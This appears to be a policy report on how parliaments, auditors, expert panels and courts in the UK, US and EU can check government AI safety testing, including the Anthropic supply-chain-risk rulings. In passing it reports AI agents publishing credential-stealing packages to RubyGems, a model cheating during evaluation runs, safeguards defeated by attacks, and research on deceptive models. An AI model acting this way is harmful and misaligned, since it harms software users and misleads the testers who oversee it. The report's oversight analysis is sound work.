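Asking AISI and the developer the same question separately is especially useful. If they give different dates, the committee has found a problem without having to judge the test.

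Members should also ask for figures that cover a stated period. In October 2025 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models since its creation, and he gave the same figure in April 2026. Both answers can be true, but members can't work out from them how many models AISI tested in the six months between.

After the Hugging Face attack, US Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded records of its policies and its handling of rogue AI activity by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its account. Congress had earlier sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline, but The Next Web (2026) reported on 2 September that Congress had received only a partial reply.

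On 18 September, the deadline Onwurah had set, another minister answered all of her letter except the safety questions and said that Narayan would respond to those separately. Five days later Narayan told Byrne's committee, which had asked about regulation, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A committee would need a list of the options and a date for the decision to have something it could check.

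### Advice for the UK Parliament

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, explains research to members of both Houses. Its staff work for Parliament, and a board of MPs, peers and outside experts guides their choice of subjects. To write a POSTnote, a briefing of a few pages, staff review published studies, interview people from universities, industry and government, and send a draft to outside reviewers. POST published an explainer on AI in December 2023. POST is a good source for a member who needs to know what red-teaming is, but it has no right to see AISI's unpublished results.

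A select committee can also appoint specialist advisers, usually academics or practitioners whom it pays by the day. They suggest witnesses, draft questions and comment on evidence, including papers that the committee receives in private. They report only to the committee, so the public may never hear about a weakness that an adviser finds in a test. A former AISI employee would understand its methods best, but Mint's *AI oversight* reports that AISI's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements.

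Ministers sometimes supply expertise as well. In January 2025, as technology secretary, Kyle (2025) sent Onwurah the *International AI Safety Report*, to which 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report assesses the science and makes no policy recommendations. It can help members understand a test result, but AISI hosted its secretariat, so a committee investigating AISI would want another source too.

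### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created its own technical adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board and appointed its director. Committee chairs could request a study for themselves or on behalf of the minority. The board could issue subpoenas by majority vote.

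For each major study, OTA's staff set up an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties, such as companies and campaigners. The staff commissioned some of the research from contractors and sent drafts to many reviewers. Panel members gave advice but did not have to endorse the report, so one company's representative could not block a conclusion. The final report usually set out several policies and their likely effects, without recommending one.

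A full OTA study often took one to two years, and critics said that some arrived too late to affect a vote. Some Republicans also distrusted the office because of its sceptical reports on President Reagan's plan to defend against nuclear missiles. After winning control of Congress in 1994, the party promised to cut the legislature's own costs, and OTA, with a budget of about $22m a year, was an easy target. The board had equal numbers from each party, which had kept either one from controlling the office, but the new majority was still able to end its funding.

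Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for reviving or redesigning OTA because Congress now gets much of its AI expertise from lobbyists, the executive and a small group of outside experts, not all of them fully independent. Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill to revive OTA, and the free-market think tank R Street has also argued for it.

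OTA's old method would suit questions that change slowly, such as whether tests on simulated networks predict attacks on real ones. It would be too slow for a dispute about one AI model, since the developer might have replaced the model several times before the report appeared. A new office would therefore also need a few staff who could answer a committee's questions within days.

### The Government Accountability Office

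The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has taken over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2019 it created a team for science and technology assessment, whose scientists and engineers write long studies and two-page explainers, and help with audits. In 2021 it published a framework that gives auditors questions to ask about an AI system's governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO's head serves a single 15-year term. The president chooses from candidates recommended by a commission of congressional leaders, and the Senate must confirm the choice.

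In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government on management, reviewed the options for Congress and recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reopening OTA. GAO has a clear advantage in overseeing CAISSI because its auditors can see CAISSI's records. But they have no general right to a developer's internal records, so they might find that CAISSI reported its results honestly without learning that the developer had supplied the wrong version of its model.

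### The reactor safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is the best existing model for a standing group of experts who check a government's safety evaluations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator of nuclear power, appoints up to 15 members, mostly engineers and scientists, to four-year terms. They read power reactor applications and the staff's safety evaluations, question the applicants and the staff, and report to the commissioners, who make the decision. The committee's reports are public, apart from classified parts, and its meetings are mostly open.

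In June 1956, the committee's predecessor told the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, that it did not have enough information to be sure that a planned reactor near Detroit could operate there without danger to the public. The commission kept this advice confidential and approved construction in August. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to review such applications and publish its reports. The reactor partly melted in 1966 without injuring anyone, but the accident does not prove that the advisers were right about the site.

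A similar committee could read AISI's unpublished evaluations and say publicly whether the tests supported the conclusions. Parliament should approve its members, since experts chosen by a minister alone may be less likely to criticise the minister's testers. The act that creates the committee should also guarantee it staff, because the American committee now has only its statute to protect it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to reduce that committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum.

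### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act gives experts a formal way to warn the AI Office. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a panel of 60 experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the Act's systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons, and the AI Office can then decide whether to investigate.

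The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel issues alerts. Members can prepare an alert without a request from the AI Office, but a majority of the whole panel, at least 31 of 60 members, must approve it. If they need a developer's confidential information, the member leading the task must get support from a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse it on security grounds.

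Even if the AI Office agrees, only the lead member and the contributors, normally two, may see what the developer sends. At least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would therefore come from members who had not seen that evidence. This restriction protects trade secrets, but it could make cautious experts reluctant to vote for an alert. The three members could reduce this problem by writing their colleagues a summary that leaves out trade secrets.

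The panel is better placed to help the AI Office check developers than to help MEPs oversee the AI Office itself. The Commission chooses the panel's members and, on the panel's recommendation, appoints its chair. The AI Office helps run its secretariat. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, belongs to the panel and is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. He should not take part in any panel review of an evaluation he advised on.

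The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The AI Office can also act without an alert. On 29 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of them about model security and independent evaluations. The Commission has not publicly named the developers that received the safety questions, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

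MEPs have their own technology assessment panel, STOA, which commissions studies, but the AI Act gives it no right to developers' information. The Commission could help by telling Parliament when it receives an alert and what it did in response, even if it had to leave out the model's name.

| Body | Who appoints | What it can see | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST | Parliament employs the staff | Published research and what interviewees share | Both Houses and the public |
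| Specialist adviser | The select committee | The committee's evidence, including private papers | The committee |
| OTA, until 1995 | A board of 12 members of Congress chose the director | What agencies and companies shared, or the board subpoenaed | Congressional committees, mostly in public |
| GAO's technology team | GAO, whose head the president appoints | Federal agencies' records | Congress, mostly in public |
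| Reactor safeguards committee | The nuclear regulator | Licence applications and the regulator's safety evaluations | The regulator, mostly in public |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | Public evidence, and developers' information if the AI Office agrees | The AI Office, with public opinions where confidentiality allows |

### Experts in court

In an English civil case, each side can call an expert if the judge permits it. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to the side that pays. Judges can also order the experts to meet and write down what they agree on, what they dispute and why.

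That procedure would suit a dispute over an AI test. If a developer and a regulator disagreed about METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, their experts could probably agree on what happened in each run and might disagree only about how to score the runs in which the model cheated. The judge could then decide that question without having to master the whole test.

An English judge can order both sides to share one expert. This is cheaper, but risky in a young field where another qualified person might reach a different answer. The judge can also appoint an assessor, a specialist who helps the court understand the evidence. Courts have long used experienced mariners as assessors in ship collision cases. The parties see any report the assessor writes before the trial, but they cannot cross-examine the assessor, so a mistaken explanation may be harder to correct.

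American federal judges must decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the testimony to be admitted. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors they might consider, including whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its error rate, and whether specialists generally accept it. Many AI evaluations would do well on testability but badly on error rate, because nobody yet knows how often models that pass go on to cause harm.

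Federal judges can also appoint their own experts, whom both sides may question, but they seldom do. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to examine claims that silicone breast implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not support such a link. The panel gave many courts a common account of the science, but it took two years, and an AI developer would release several new models in that time.

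Asterisk proposes a federally funded network of technical experts to help courts, state attorneys general and regulators. It would be based at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, with legal safeguards for its neutrality. A judge could use it in a dispute between a customer and a developer. But in a case against the federal government, the other side could fairly object to experts paid by the government, so the judge should choose someone else.

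These methods matter less when a court reviews a public decision, because judges mainly examine the documents the decision-maker had and leave technical choices to the specialists.

### The ARIA chair and Anthropic

In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who had advised the Prime Minister on AI, was taking what she called "a global lobbying role" at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, which funds a good deal of AI research. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and when it would consider a conflict too serious to manage by keeping someone out of certain decisions.

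Clifford decided on 6 September to resign. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah in a reply on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed conditions with the department's interim permanent secretary in August. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. The public heard about the job on 2 September, 33 days after officials did.

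McDonald let Clifford remain as chair until 6 November under stricter conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic in that time, and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the conditions. These were sensible precautions, but McDonald did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious to manage. A rule about information is also hard to enforce, because nobody can see whether a person has used something he remembers from another job.

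Byrne had asked the department on 7 September to publish its assessment and the advice behind it. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee also complained that the department had not told it directly about the resignation. McDonald's letter to Onwurah summarised the conditions but did not enclose the original assessment, so Onwurah could not judge how thorough it had been.

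ARIA already had a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI suppliers. Anthropic said Clifford took no part in the licence discussions and could not see them, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. No minister or company has been shown to have acted on the conflict, and ARIA does not test models for AISI. But Parliament had relied on Clifford's knowledge before. He explained the voluntary testing system to MPs in 2023, and Onwurah's committee questioned him about ARIA on 3 September 2025, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025).

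Excluding everyone with industry experience would leave too few experts. Mint reported that AISI has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. During their term, members of the EU panel may not work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban doesn't cover jobs they take afterwards. Members must also publish their interests, including relevant interests of close relatives.

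How it applies to people who run testing organisations is less obvious. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on a 2025 study of deceptive models. That experience makes him useful to the panel, but he should stand aside when it discusses a model Apollo helped to test. Select committees should ask their own advisers about past clients, shares and current job negotiations, since Clifford's conflict began before he started the new job.

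### Whether experts replace elected members

Critics of expert committees fear that members who cannot follow the evidence will adopt the conclusions of their advisers, whom voters cannot remove. Technical advice also involves political choices, such as which harms count as serious and how much danger is acceptable. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of American regulatory agencies, Sheila Jasanoff argued that scientific advisers help draw the line between science and policy. A further difficulty with AI is that many specialists in its dangers chose the field because they already thought those dangers were grave.

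Supporters reply that members depend on experts anyway. Without their own advisers, members have to accept what AISI tells the minister or a company tells the press. A second expert at least lets them hear a disagreement. Advice also leaves the decision with whoever has the authority to make it. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the Detroit reactor despite its advisers' doubts, and Congress objected chiefly because the public could not see those doubts.

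Committee members can more easily tell technical advice from political judgement when the advice is public and the advisers come from more than one school of thought. When one adviser reports in private, members may repeat a political judgement without recognising it. An adviser can tell a committee how often a chatbot's safeguards failed and explain what an attacker could do with the answers. Ministers and Parliament should decide whether the chatbot stays on sale. The adviser's view on that decision should appear separately, with the reasons of any expert who disagrees.

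## What courts can review

If a minister takes a chatbot off the market, its developer can ask a judge to overturn the decision, but AISI only gives advice, which doesn't change anyone's legal rights. Courts mostly review decisions, so anyone who objects to a test must first find a decision that resulted from it. As of early December 2026, no court in the UK, US or EU seems to have ruled on whether an evaluation by AISI, CAISI or the AI Office was sound.

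In a hypothetical government test, 12 of 40 attacks get past a chatbot's safeguards. In one case, the government stops public bodies from buying the chatbot, and the developer sues because it thinks the testers used the wrong settings. In the other, the government does nothing, and a patients' group sues. Its members' hospitals use the chatbot, and the group believes that the testers saw only an early version or that the minister ignored their warning.

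### Suing a British minister

English judges are fairly flexible about what they will review. In *Re Pergamon Press* (1970), the Court of Appeal held that inspectors investigating Robert Maxwell's publishing company had to treat its directors fairly. The court reasoned that the inspectors' report could ruin reputations even though it would decide nothing. A developer could argue that AISI should let the developer respond before publishing a bad result. AISI already reports its findings to developers, so AISI would seldom lose such a case.

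The developer would do better to challenge the ban on buying its chatbot. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a minister can put a supplier that threatens national security on a debarment list. The supplier can appeal to the High Court, but only on the ground that the minister made a material mistake of law. It could challenge most other restrictions by judicial review.

A claimant in a judicial review needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter. Campaign groups often qualify. In 1994 the World Development Movement successfully challenged £234m of British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia, although it had no financial stake. But a claimant must normally act promptly, and within three months at most, and a patients' group might not hear about a test in that time.

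Judges can quash a decision if the official had no legal power to make it, used an unfair procedure, or reached a conclusion that no reasonable official could have reached. In *Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords, then the highest court, said that a minister must also take reasonable steps to find out the relevant facts. A minister who approved a chatbot for hospitals without asking which version AISI had tested might fail that requirement.

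A complaint about AISI itself would be weaker, because no act requires AISI to test anything. The minister can also reject AISI's advice after properly considering it. The group might have a stronger case if it could show that AISI departed from its published methods, since public bodies must follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lumba* (2011). This gives AISI a reason to publish less about how it tests.

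Neither claimant should expect the judge to decide whether the test was scientifically right. *Mott* (2016) concerned new limits on a man's salmon catch in the Severn estuary. A High Court judge had found the science behind the limits irrational, but the Court of Appeal disagreed, because judges should give an expert regulator extra latitude on scientific questions. Mott still won in 2018, when the Supreme Court held that the Environment Agency had violated his property rights by removing at least 95% of the benefit of his fishery without compensation. A developer could similarly lose an argument about the quality of a test but win one about how harshly the government treated the company.

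Judges defer even more on national security. In *Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary was better placed than a court to judge whether a man's presence in Britain endangered security. *Begum* (2021) concerned Shamima Begum, who had joined Islamic State as a schoolgirl and wanted to return to Britain to appeal against the loss of her citizenship. The Supreme Court criticised the Court of Appeal for making its own assessment of the risk of letting her return.

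In *Rehman*, Lord Hoffmann justified this deference by arguing that decisions with such serious consequences should rest with people whom the public can remove. His argument assumes that the public and its representatives can find out enough to judge the minister, so it is less convincing when the minister won't tell MPs which models AISI has tested.

The patients' group might gain most from the duty of candour. In a judicial review, the government must explain to the court how it reached its decision, including facts that harm its case. A government lawyer who knew that AISI had tested only an early version could not let a judge believe otherwise if the point mattered to the case. The government usually meets this duty by providing witness statements and the main documents. Judges can order more disclosure, but they seldom allow a general search through a department's files.

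### Secret evidence and evidence from Parliament

Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can hear part of a civil case in secret, using a closed material procedure. The government must show that disclosing the evidence would damage national security, and the judge must be satisfied that a closed hearing serves the fair and effective administration of justice. The judge sees evidence that the claimant is not allowed to see. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, argues for the claimant but, after reading the secret material, generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the claimant.

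Commercial secrets don't qualify for this procedure. A judge can instead let the other side's lawyers and experts read them if they promise confidentiality. A court would therefore need to handle the developer's training methods separately from a warning from GCHQ.

Critics object that a claimant can't answer accusations he hasn't heard. The government's main alternative is to claim public interest immunity, which removes the evidence from the case, so the judge can't rely on it either. A closed hearing can therefore help the patients' group if the secret evidence shows that the minister ignored a clear warning. But special advocates have complained for years that in practice they can't call their own experts. Without one, an advocate who read in a secret report that 12 of 40 attacks had worked might not think to ask which filters were on. The judge could reduce this risk by appointing a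 security-cleared assessor.

The claimants would also have trouble using evidence from Parliament. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 forbids courts to question "proceedings in Parliament". Lawyers can quote the official record to prove what a minister said or what government policy was, but they can't ask a judge to find that the minister misled MPs. In a 2008 case about the Office of Government Commerce, the High Court held that a tribunal should not have relied on a select committee's opinion when it decided a dispute over documents.

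The patients' group therefore couldn't use the November report from Byrne's committee to prove that AISI's tests were weak. It would have to ask the committee's witnesses to give their evidence again in court. This rule lets MPs and witnesses speak without fear of a lawsuit, but it also limits how much a judge can use what a committee learns.

### Finding a decision in American law

American federal courts require more from claimants, who must show that the defendant has caused them a concrete injury, or is about to, and that the court can remedy it. A developer that loses government contracts will easily meet this test, but the patients' group would probably have difficulty. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone but did not prescribe it lacked standing to sue. Patients whose hospital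 uses the chatbot have a stronger connection to the danger, but a judge may still find it too speculative that an undetected fault will hurt them.

Congress could make it easier for such a group to sue. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue because they had been denied information they believed a statute entitled them to. If Congress amended the AI Security and Innovation Act to require publication of assessments, a group that wanted to read a missing assessment might have standing for that reason alone.

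The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the main law under which people challenge federal agencies, generally allows review only of "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. In that case, the Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another agency to keep more water in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish. The Supreme Court let ranchers and irrigation districts challenge the advice because the other agency risked penalties for ignoring it.

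Nobody risks a penalty for ignoring CAISI. Its position resembles that of the commerce secretary in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). The Supreme Court held that the secretary's census report to the president was not final, because the president could still change the figures, and that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. On that reasoning, Z.ai could not sue CAISI merely for giving its model a poor score. The patients' group couldn't make CAISI run a better test either, because courts can compel an agency to take a specific action only if the law requires it.

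These rules also matter for the reported transfer of CAISSI's leaders to the White House. Under the Act, a claimant can challenge a final decision by the commerce secretary as badly reasoned. If the president makes the same decision himself, the claimant must usually argue that he broke the Constitution or had no legal power to act, which is harder to prove.

If the developer gets past these obstacles, the judge will treat questions of science and questions of law differently. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would release no radiation, saying that judges must be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A forecast of what a chatbot might help a terrorist do fits that description.

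*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading as they had for 40 years. The developer would therefore have a better chance of showing that the law did not cover its chatbot than of showing that CAISSI had misjudged the danger.

American courts have no general equivalent of the British closed hearing. Judges sometimes read classified evidence alone when they review an agency's decision. In other cases the government can claim the state secrets privilege, which removes evidence and sometimes ends the case. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft and asked for the accident report. The justices upheld the government's claim without reading the report. The report, which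 became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board. A judge who takes an official's word about a secret AI evaluation could make the same mistake.

### The June 2026 restrictions

The American restrictions on Mythos and Fable are the closest a CAISI test has come to a decision that a developer could challenge in court. A member of the House of Lords said on 16 June that the Trump administration had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block access to the models for anyone who was not a US citizen. According to the record on Westminster Brief, the minister confirmed that nobody could use them, even in the United States. Another peer understood that the Americans had acted because of security flaws.

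The Commerce Department formally made the decision, according to Transformer. Chris Fall, who then led CAISI, reportedly briefed officials or was briefed on what the model could do, but the centre was only "peripherally involved". Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, later pressed the department to restore access. CAISI played a similarly small part when officials delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

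Anthropic might have found it hard to challenge the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such controls, exempts most decisions made under it from Administrative Procedure Act review. If the department relied on that law, Anthropic would have had to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A company that also needs the government's permission to sell its next model has good reason to negotiate rather than sue.

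No court seems to have ruled on the restrictions, and the government lifted them before a normal lawsuit could have reached a judgment. The public therefore still doesn't know whether CAISI's test supported the restrictions, or whether the people who made the decision had read the results. A fault that endangered computer networks could have justified acting within 90 minutes and hearing from the company afterwards. GAO auditors are better placed than a judge to find out whether such a fault existed, because they don't need an injured claimant.

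### Two rulings on Anthropic

American judges have, however, reviewed the government's claim that Anthropic itself was a security risk. In late 2025 the Pentagon began demanding the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes.

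One of those statutes sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed one case there and another in California. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Four weeks later, two of three D.C. Circuit judges ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

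| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered by the statute | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether bad intent is necessary | Yes | No |
| Evidence of a risk | No basis for suspecting covert sabotage | "Ample support" |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | Should have come before the decision | Could come afterwards |
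| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful |

The different wording of the statutes explains part of the split. All the judges interpreted the law for themselves. The Washington majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, used similar methods and the law's history to conclude that Congress meant intentional subversion by deceptive means. On the size of the risk, the majority said it owed the Pentagon "more deference" because the question involved national security.

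Judge Lin also accepted that the government deserved deference, but she examined how officials had reached their conclusion. The entire justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Michael warned in the memo that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's staff said in sworn statements that they could not access a model once the Pentagon installed it, and that the Pentagon tested every new version first.

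The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. Judge Lin also considered an email Michael had sent Anthropic the day after the designation became final, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. This evidence gave her reason to doubt that he saw the company as a saboteur, and she didn't need a second technical opinion to assess it.

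*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the Washington majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change its behaviour through updates. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. The majority relied on a fact more specific to Anthropic, that the company had built restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked.

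Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who backed the government in the Washington case, defends that concern. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he agrees with Judge Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a supplier limits lawful military uses. An army needs to know in advance whether its software will work. That is a strong reason to choose another supplier, which both sides agreed the Pentagon could do, but a weaker one to label the company a security threat and stop contractors from using its products in Pentagon work.

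The courts also disagreed about when a company should be allowed to respond. Judge Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August 2026 decision about Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had put on a list of "Chinese military companies". Under that decision, the government must warn such a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before applying the label, unless there is a real emergency. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted a reply after the label was applied because the matter was urgent, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

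The Washington ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take this one because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

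Neither court reviewed a CAISI evaluation, because the Pentagon did not rely on one. If the Washington court could defer to a short memo by an official with a stake in the outcome, it would probably have deferred at least as much to a documented test by CAISI's specialists. The California case suggests that such a test could still be challenged if officials wrote the report after the decision, ignored contrary results or gave the court a different reason from the one in the report.

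Judge Lin's ruling is also unusual because it enforced a duty to inform legislators. The statute required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical notices that omitted this information, and the committees did not ask for more. The judge counted the omission among the errors that made the designation unlawful. If Parliament required AISI's minister to give a committee reasons before restricting a model, a developer might enforce that duty in court even if the committee did not.

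### When Congress goes to court

Congress can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena. If a House committee demands CAISI's finished but unpublished assessments and the White House tells officials to refuse, the House can hold an official in contempt and refer the case for prosecution. But the prosecutors work for the Justice Department, which rarely charges an official for following the president's instructions. The House's other main option is a civil lawsuit.

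Such lawsuits are slow. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He testified in June 2021, under a settlement and after a change of president. The D.C. Circuit had ruled that the committee had standing, but it never finally decided whether any law entitled the House to bring the case.

A committee that wants to know, for example, which version of a model CAISI tested may get the answer sooner from the developer. A company can't claim the president's privilege for itself, and a statute lets the Senate enforce subpoenas in court against private parties, though not against federal officials acting in their official roles. In March 2016 the Senate sued the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, for refusing to hand over documents, and won an order within five months.

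### The European courts

The AI Office can issue binding orders, so the EU's courts have more to review. They will not normally consider a complaint about an evaluation alone. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court of Justice refused to review a preliminary step in an investigation because the step did not change IBM's legal position. The developer could ask the courts to annul a decision ordering it to hand over its chatbot for testing or withdraw the chatbot from sale. It would have a little over two months to apply, and the order would normally stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

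The developer also has rights before the Commission decides. The AI Act borrows a rule from product safety law that gives a company at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, unless the matter is too urgent. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and consider its reply. If the Commission skips either step, a court could annul the decision for that reason alone, even if the chatbot was dangerous.

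European judges look fairly closely at complex technical decisions. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a ban on a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles. It accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters, but held that judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and can support the conclusion. In the chatbot example, judges would ask whether the 12 successful attacks really happened, whether the AI Office recorded the model version and the settings, and why the fault required a withdrawal instead of a repair.

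This review can be demanding. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06bn for using rebates to exclude a rival. The case partly depended on a detailed economic test of whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched Intel's prices. In 2022 the General Court found errors in how the Commission had carried out the test and annulled the fine. The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. A developer could hope for a similarly close examination of the AI Office's work, but Intel waited 15 years for the final ruling.

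Judges have the most freedom when they review fines. Under the AI Act, they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If the Commission fined a developer €600m, a court that agreed that the developer broke the rules but thought the violation less serious could lower the fine to €200m itself. English and American judges, by contrast, usually send a flawed decision back to the official who made it.

The patients' group would struggle in the EU too. Under *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), someone who challenges a decision addressed to another person must usually show that it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied this rule to families from several countries who said the EU's climate targets were too weak. It dismissed their case even though climate change was already harming them. Patients who use a popular chatbot would face the same objection.

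An action for failure to act would not help patients much. They could ask the Commission to evaluate the chatbot and sue if it did not respond within two months. But the Act lets the Commission choose which models to evaluate, and gives them no right to demand an evaluation. Patients could complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise the AI Office but can't overturn its decisions. They could also sue a hospital in a national court, which could ask the Court of Justice what the Act means.

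Unlike the group, the European Parliament can sue the Commission without showing any personal interest. In 2021 it sued the Commission for failing to use a new power to withhold money from governments that undermine the rule of law. It dropped the case after the Commission started using the power against Hungary. It could sue again if the AI Office neglected a clear legal duty, but a decision not to test a particular model would be much harder to challenge.

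Court rulings could also affect which "serious incidents" developers must report to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal research group LawAI, points out that the definition of the term was written for finished AI systems and may not cover a cyberattack that causes no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches in the definition, but they don't bind judges.

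OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the software package registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal passwords and other credentials. If the Commission fined a company for such an omission, the court would have to decide whether the law required a report. If the court interpreted the reporting requirement narrowly, MEPs would be relying on a supervisor, the AI Office, that might never learn of future attacks.

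### How much a judge can add

Courts are good at making officials give their reasons. Within six months, the California case had made public the Pentagon's memo, its emails with Anthropic and its notices to Congress, and had led the government to abandon its main technical claim. Neither side could ignore a difficult question, as ministers sometimes do in a parliamentary hearing. A minister who expects to defend a restriction in court also has good reason to ask beforehand which version the testers used and to record the answer.

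Judges can do much less about a badly designed test, because they mostly consider only the documents officials had at the time. Judge Lin read a technical statement by an Anthropic manager as background, but said she was not using it to decide whether the Pentagon's choice was wise. A developer therefore couldn't expect to win by hiring METR to repeat CAISI's test, even if the new score was better.

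Winning in court may also change little. If a judge finds that a minister gave poor reasons for a ban, the minister can often impose it again with better ones. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, even after agreeing to expedite it. In April, it refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, describing the cost to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

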